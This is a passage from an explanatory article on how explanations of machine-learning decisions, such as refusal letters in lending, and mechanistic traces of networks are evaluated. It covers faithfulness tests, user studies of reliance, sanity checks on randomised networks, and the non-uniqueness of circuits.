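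The bias experiments give a more practical reason to study the network's weights. Nguyen and Tan's edit worked on a prompt written as a paragraph but failed on one written as a bulleted list, and they don't know why. Karvonen and Marks's edit worked on every kind of prompt they tried, but lenders will eventually write kinds they didn't try. Explaining decisions one at a time can't rule out that race will affect the next one. The weights are the same for every prompt, so someone who understood them would know in advance where an edit would fail.

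Anthropic still has this hope. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe it as reading a network "the way we read a computer program". They also explain why this is hard even after the right features have been found. All the features have to pass through the residual stream, which has too little room to keep them apart, so the weights can seem to connect unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. If an auditor found a strong connection in a bank's model from a feature for Black-sounding names to one for refusal, the connection could reflect discrimination or be one of these accidents.

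Turner and colleagues are trying to tell the difference. They trained a one-layer language model and scored each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps or harms the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues are wary of such small models because their quirks may not appear in larger ones. A one-layer model also couldn't assess a loan. For now, a lender has to repeat the name test whenever it rewrites its prompt.

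## How each kind of explanation is checked

A lender can change the name on an application from Connor to Lakesha to see whether its model treats them differently, but this test doesn't show whether the reasons in its refusal letters are good. A good explanation of a decision has to be faithful to the model and usable by the person who receives it. A trace also has to be faithful, but engineers judge it by whether it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the network.

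### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse how convincing an explanation is with how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used, which Jacovi and Goldberg suggest may be the worst outcome.

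Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether it is right would already understand the model. Comparing the explanation with one that a person wrote also measures only plausibility, since the model may have reached its answer in a way no person would.

An explanation can improve people's decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Yet the highlights would not show how the model reached its answer.

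Researchers can test faithfulness without asking anyone's opinion by erasing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. They then measure two gaps:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\text{all inputs}) - f(\text{top inputs erased})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\text{all inputs}) - f(\text{only top inputs kept})$$

If the ranking is faithful, erasing the top-ranked input should change the prediction a lot, and keeping it while erasing the others should change the prediction little. The applicant with a short credit history and missed payments had a predicted risk of 36%, and every method ranked the missed payments first. Erasing the missed payments lowers the risk to 14%, a gap of 22 points. Keeping them and erasing the short history lowers it to 20%, a gap of 16 points. The missed payments matter most, but a letter that cited only them would leave much of the score unexplained. Erasing inputs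 can also create unrealistic applicant files, as LIME and SHAP do.

Under another common test, a method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. The test is based on the assumption that such models must reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. Sundararajan and colleagues set the same requirement for input attribution. The requirement suits explanations of a decision, such as refusal letters, but not traces, because the two models may reach the same predictions by different steps.

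Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging how faithful a method is for a particular task or group of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Like Rudin, they expect any explanation simpler than the model to fail on some inputs. A lender might find, for example, that its explanations are reliable for most applicants but poor for those with unusual incomes.

### Three levels of evaluation

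Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. The examples here apply their three levels to a lender:

| Level | Participants and task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Refused applicants use their letters to look for mistakes in their files |
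| Human-grounded | Any people, simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the model's decision |
| Functionally grounded | No people, a measurable stand-in | Software counts the variables in each explanation |

The first level gives the best evidence, but it is expensive and takes people away from their other work. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones that people write, since an explanation may be better than none but still worse than a short note from a loan officer.

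At the second level, researchers can ask volunteers to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or to say what would have to change to get a different output. They can also show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better, though this raises the problem of plausibility again.

Functionally grounded tests take little time or money, but are informative only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in measure matters. For example, counting an explanation's variables makes sense if people understand shorter explanations better. Google DeepMind's team had this problem when it used reconstruction accuracy as a stand-in for the quality of its sparse autoencoders.

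Some researchers now use language models in place of volunteers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o predict whether a model's output would go up, go down or stay about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% when also given a written narrative, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The narratives might help people more or less than they helped these two models, so the result can't replace a study of people.

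### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Most user studies give people advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation, and record what they decide. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. The accuracy of people's decisions alone doesn't measure either one well, because someone who accepts everything an accurate system suggests will usually be right without exercising any judgment.

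In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 306 people to judge ten loan applications, each with 11 input variables. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. One group got only the advice, while the other four could also explore explanations, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, through a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces.

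| Average result | Advice only | Advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 74% | 85–89% |
| Final decision was right | 62% | 63–67% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and their own was wrong | 35% | 48–60% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 57% | 11–29% |

The explanations made people agree with the AI more, but the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. People gave up many right answers they would otherwise have kept. The worst figure, 11%, came from the group whose chat interface ran on a language model. That group was also the worst at identifying which variables mattered most, judged against SHAP's ranking. He and colleagues suspect that the interfaces made people feel they understood the system better than they did.

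The AI was right on 70% of the applications and participants across all groups were right on 64.5%, so participants would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. Over-reliance looks harmless here only because the AI was more accurate than the participants. A lender that keeps a human reviewer to catch the model's mistakes needs that reviewer to do well on the measure in the last row of the table.

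A similar experiment found some support for counterfactuals. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) divided 288 people into six groups. One had no AI, one had AI advice without an explanation, and the others each had advice with a different kind of explanation. After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone judged eight loan applications. Input attributions didn't improve accuracy significantly. According to the abstract, counterfactuals did, but in the planned analysis that result missed the study's threshold for significance (p = 0.015, against a limit of 0.01). It met the threshold only in a later analysis that also accounted for whether the AI was right. People who saw counterfactuals rated their explanations harder to understand than people who saw input attributions did, so clearer explanations aren't necessarily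 more useful.

More recent results also suggest that explanations mostly increase agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode did not change significantly (40.0% to 37.7%). If the AI is right in 80% of cases, these figures imply that people's accuracy rises from 63.9% to 67.2%. If it is right in only 30%, their accuracy falls slightly, from 49.0% to 48.8%. The explanations would be the same in both cases, and people would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

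Studies of doctors are a little more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. The improvement was significant, though 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with saliency maps added, but the further gain from the maps was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

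Results may be mixed partly because explanations help only when they tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments with this in mind. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and the explanations added little to what they could see for themselves. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that fill the gaps in their knowledge.

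Participants in the two loan experiments also acted as loan officers, deciding whether to accept the model's advice. Refused applicants don't make that decision, and an explanation that failed to help a loan officer might still help an applicant. A study of refusal letters would have to measure how often applicants find mistakes, appeal successfully or get the loan when they reapply.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

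An unfaithful method may give itself away when researchers apply it to a network with random weights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), proposed doing this with saliency maps. They started from a simple model:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The gradient of a linear model with two inputs is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so replacing the weights with random numbers also changes an explanation based on the gradient. The same should hold for a large network, since the weights contain everything it learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's weights and compared its saliency maps before and after. They did this either layer by layer until none of the original weights remained, or in a single layer while keeping the others unchanged. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it couldn't learn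 what the objects were.

Some saliency maps barely differed between trained and untrained networks, so they can't help someone find out what a network has learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed this test.

The test can also be unfair to a method. In a photograph of one object, a map may highlight the object's outline for any network because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so whether a method passes depends partly on the images.

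A lender could run the second test on its refusal letters by training a copy of its network on past applicants with their repayment records shuffled, then comparing the two networks' SHAP values. If "debt" were the main reason just as often in the copy, the letters would be no evidence that the real network had learned anything about debt.

### Testing against chance

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues extend this idea to probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which may be wrong by chance. Researchers would apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ random versions of it, count the number $k$ of random versions that score at least as well, and calculate

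$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

Suppose a probe for unstable income is 80% accurate on a lender's network, and none of 20 random networks reaches 80%. Then $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05. If two of the random networks reach 80%, $p$ is 3/21, or about 0.14, and the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the lender's network learned anything about income in training.

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 100 random versions of it. At every layer, the probes on BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing, but not significantly better than the probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, the probes on BERT did better only in the middle layers. Probes can work on the random versions because random layers preserve some information about which words a sentence contains, and a word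 often reveals its part of speech. BERT may still have learned a lot about sentiment, but the probes' success wasn't good evidence of it.

A third experiment had a more positive result. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for their names. The model's initial word representations accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to 38% after randomised layers had processed them. By the end, the trained layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so the model had learned to add information about location.

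Beating a random network is a low bar, as Méloux and colleagues say themselves. It shows that an explanation depends on training, but not that it is the right explanation. They therefore ask researchers to specify three further things: which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error over the questions $q$:

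$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[D\bigl(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{explanation's answer to } q\bigr)\bigr]$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. For a circuit, one question might be what the model would output with a certain attention head switched off. Researchers should report how large the remaining error is, how uncertain their estimate is, and whether other explanations do equally well. Some of these checks take little computation, because researchers can shuffle labels or scramble stored activations without retraining the model.

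Méloux and colleagues respond to the objection that better methods would make statistical testing unnecessary. They argue that many of the proposed improvements, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are already statistical remedies under other names. They also reply to people who judge explanations only by their usefulness, arguing that a test of usefulness can also produce a false positive if it has no random baseline. But they exempt exploratory research and studies of what people understand. The formula could show that the reasons in a refusal letter are faithful, but not that the applicant can use them.

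### A network with more than one circuit

Several explanations can fit a network equally well, even without any statistical mistake. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if enough data would single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a tiny network for which the usual test of a circuit can't single out one explanation.

The network has one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher sets everything outside it to 0:

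| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network's ordinary behaviour, so the first two columns don't distinguish them. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing each component to 1 does distinguish them, because only the circuit with both A and B gives the right output every time. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

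Earlier in 2025, Méloux, Portet and colleagues had shown how severe the problem can be in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Even this simple rule can be computed in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

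The network was small enough for researchers to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical step such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two recipes and searched for places in the network that might carry them out. The two recipes passed every intervention test in a total of 159 places, so interventions didn't single out one explanation as they had in the network with A and B.

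Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number found by the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several rules at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Researchers can't list all the circuits in a language model, so they don't know whether the problem is as bad there. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

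On a pragmatic view, an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Researchers made a similar argument in a dispute over a method for locating variables inside networks. Critics said that the method's interventions could activate pathways that normally do nothing, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

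The reply is convincing only for uses on which the competing explanations agree. "A only" and "B only" predict the tiny network's ordinary output equally well. But an engineer who believed "A only" and removed A to stop the behaviour would find that the behaviour continued, just as GPT-2 small kept answering "Mary" without its name movers. Knowing that either component is enough would be more useful to that engineer.

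Multiple explanations are less of a problem for a refused applicant. If either paying off a debt or waiting a year would have led to approval, both counterfactuals are true, and the applicant can choose the easier option. They conflict only if the lender presents one as the only way to get the loan.

### The two sets of checks compared

Barez and colleagues recommend five tests for mechanistic claims. One checks whether the components that a method scores as important have large effects when researchers intervene on them. Another measures completeness, or how much of the behaviour those components account for. A third checks whether the result is stable under a new random seed, a reworded prompt or a small change of settings. The scores of many circuits are not stable under such changes.

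The fourth is causal validity, which includes specificity as well as necessity and sufficiency. Specificity is the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. Suppose switching off some heads lowers a model's score by 3 on choosing the right name, 0.5 on grammar and 0.5 on arithmetic. Then the specificity is 3/4. If all three scores fell equally, it would be 1/3, and the heads would probably be doing something more general than choosing names. Barez and colleagues also recommend switching off random sets of components of the same size for comparison.

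The last test is whether people can use the explanation. Barez and colleagues measure this by how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour, or fix its errors, with the explanation than without it. They acknowledge that such studies are slow and expensive, that an explanation clear to a specialist may confuse others, and that the pass mark for any of the five tests is somewhat arbitrary.

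The same tests work for decision explanations, with some changes. Stability, for instance, would mean that applicants with similar files and scores get similar reasons. The last test changes most, because an applicant and an engineer need to do different things with what they learn.

| | Decision explanation | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the model reach this decision? | Which internal computations caused this output? |
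| Access needed | Often only the ability to run the model on altered inputs, though some methods need gradients | The model's weights and activations, and the ability to change them |
| Main evidence | The decision changes when the input changes | The output changes when an activation changes |
| Typical error | Giving a plausible reason that had little effect on the decision | Missing a backup component, or presenting one of several possible circuits as the only one |
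| Test of faithfulness | Erase or change the inputs it cites, and repeat the method on a randomised network | Ablate or patch the components it cites, and compare with random components and randomised networks |
| Test of completeness | See how much of the gap between this score and an approved one the reasons cover | See how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces alone |
| Test of stability | Compare the reasons given to similar applicants | Repeat the search with new seeds and reworded prompts |
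| Test of usefulness | See whether recipients can find mistakes, contest the decision or reapply successfully | See whether engineers can predict the effects of new interventions or repair the model |
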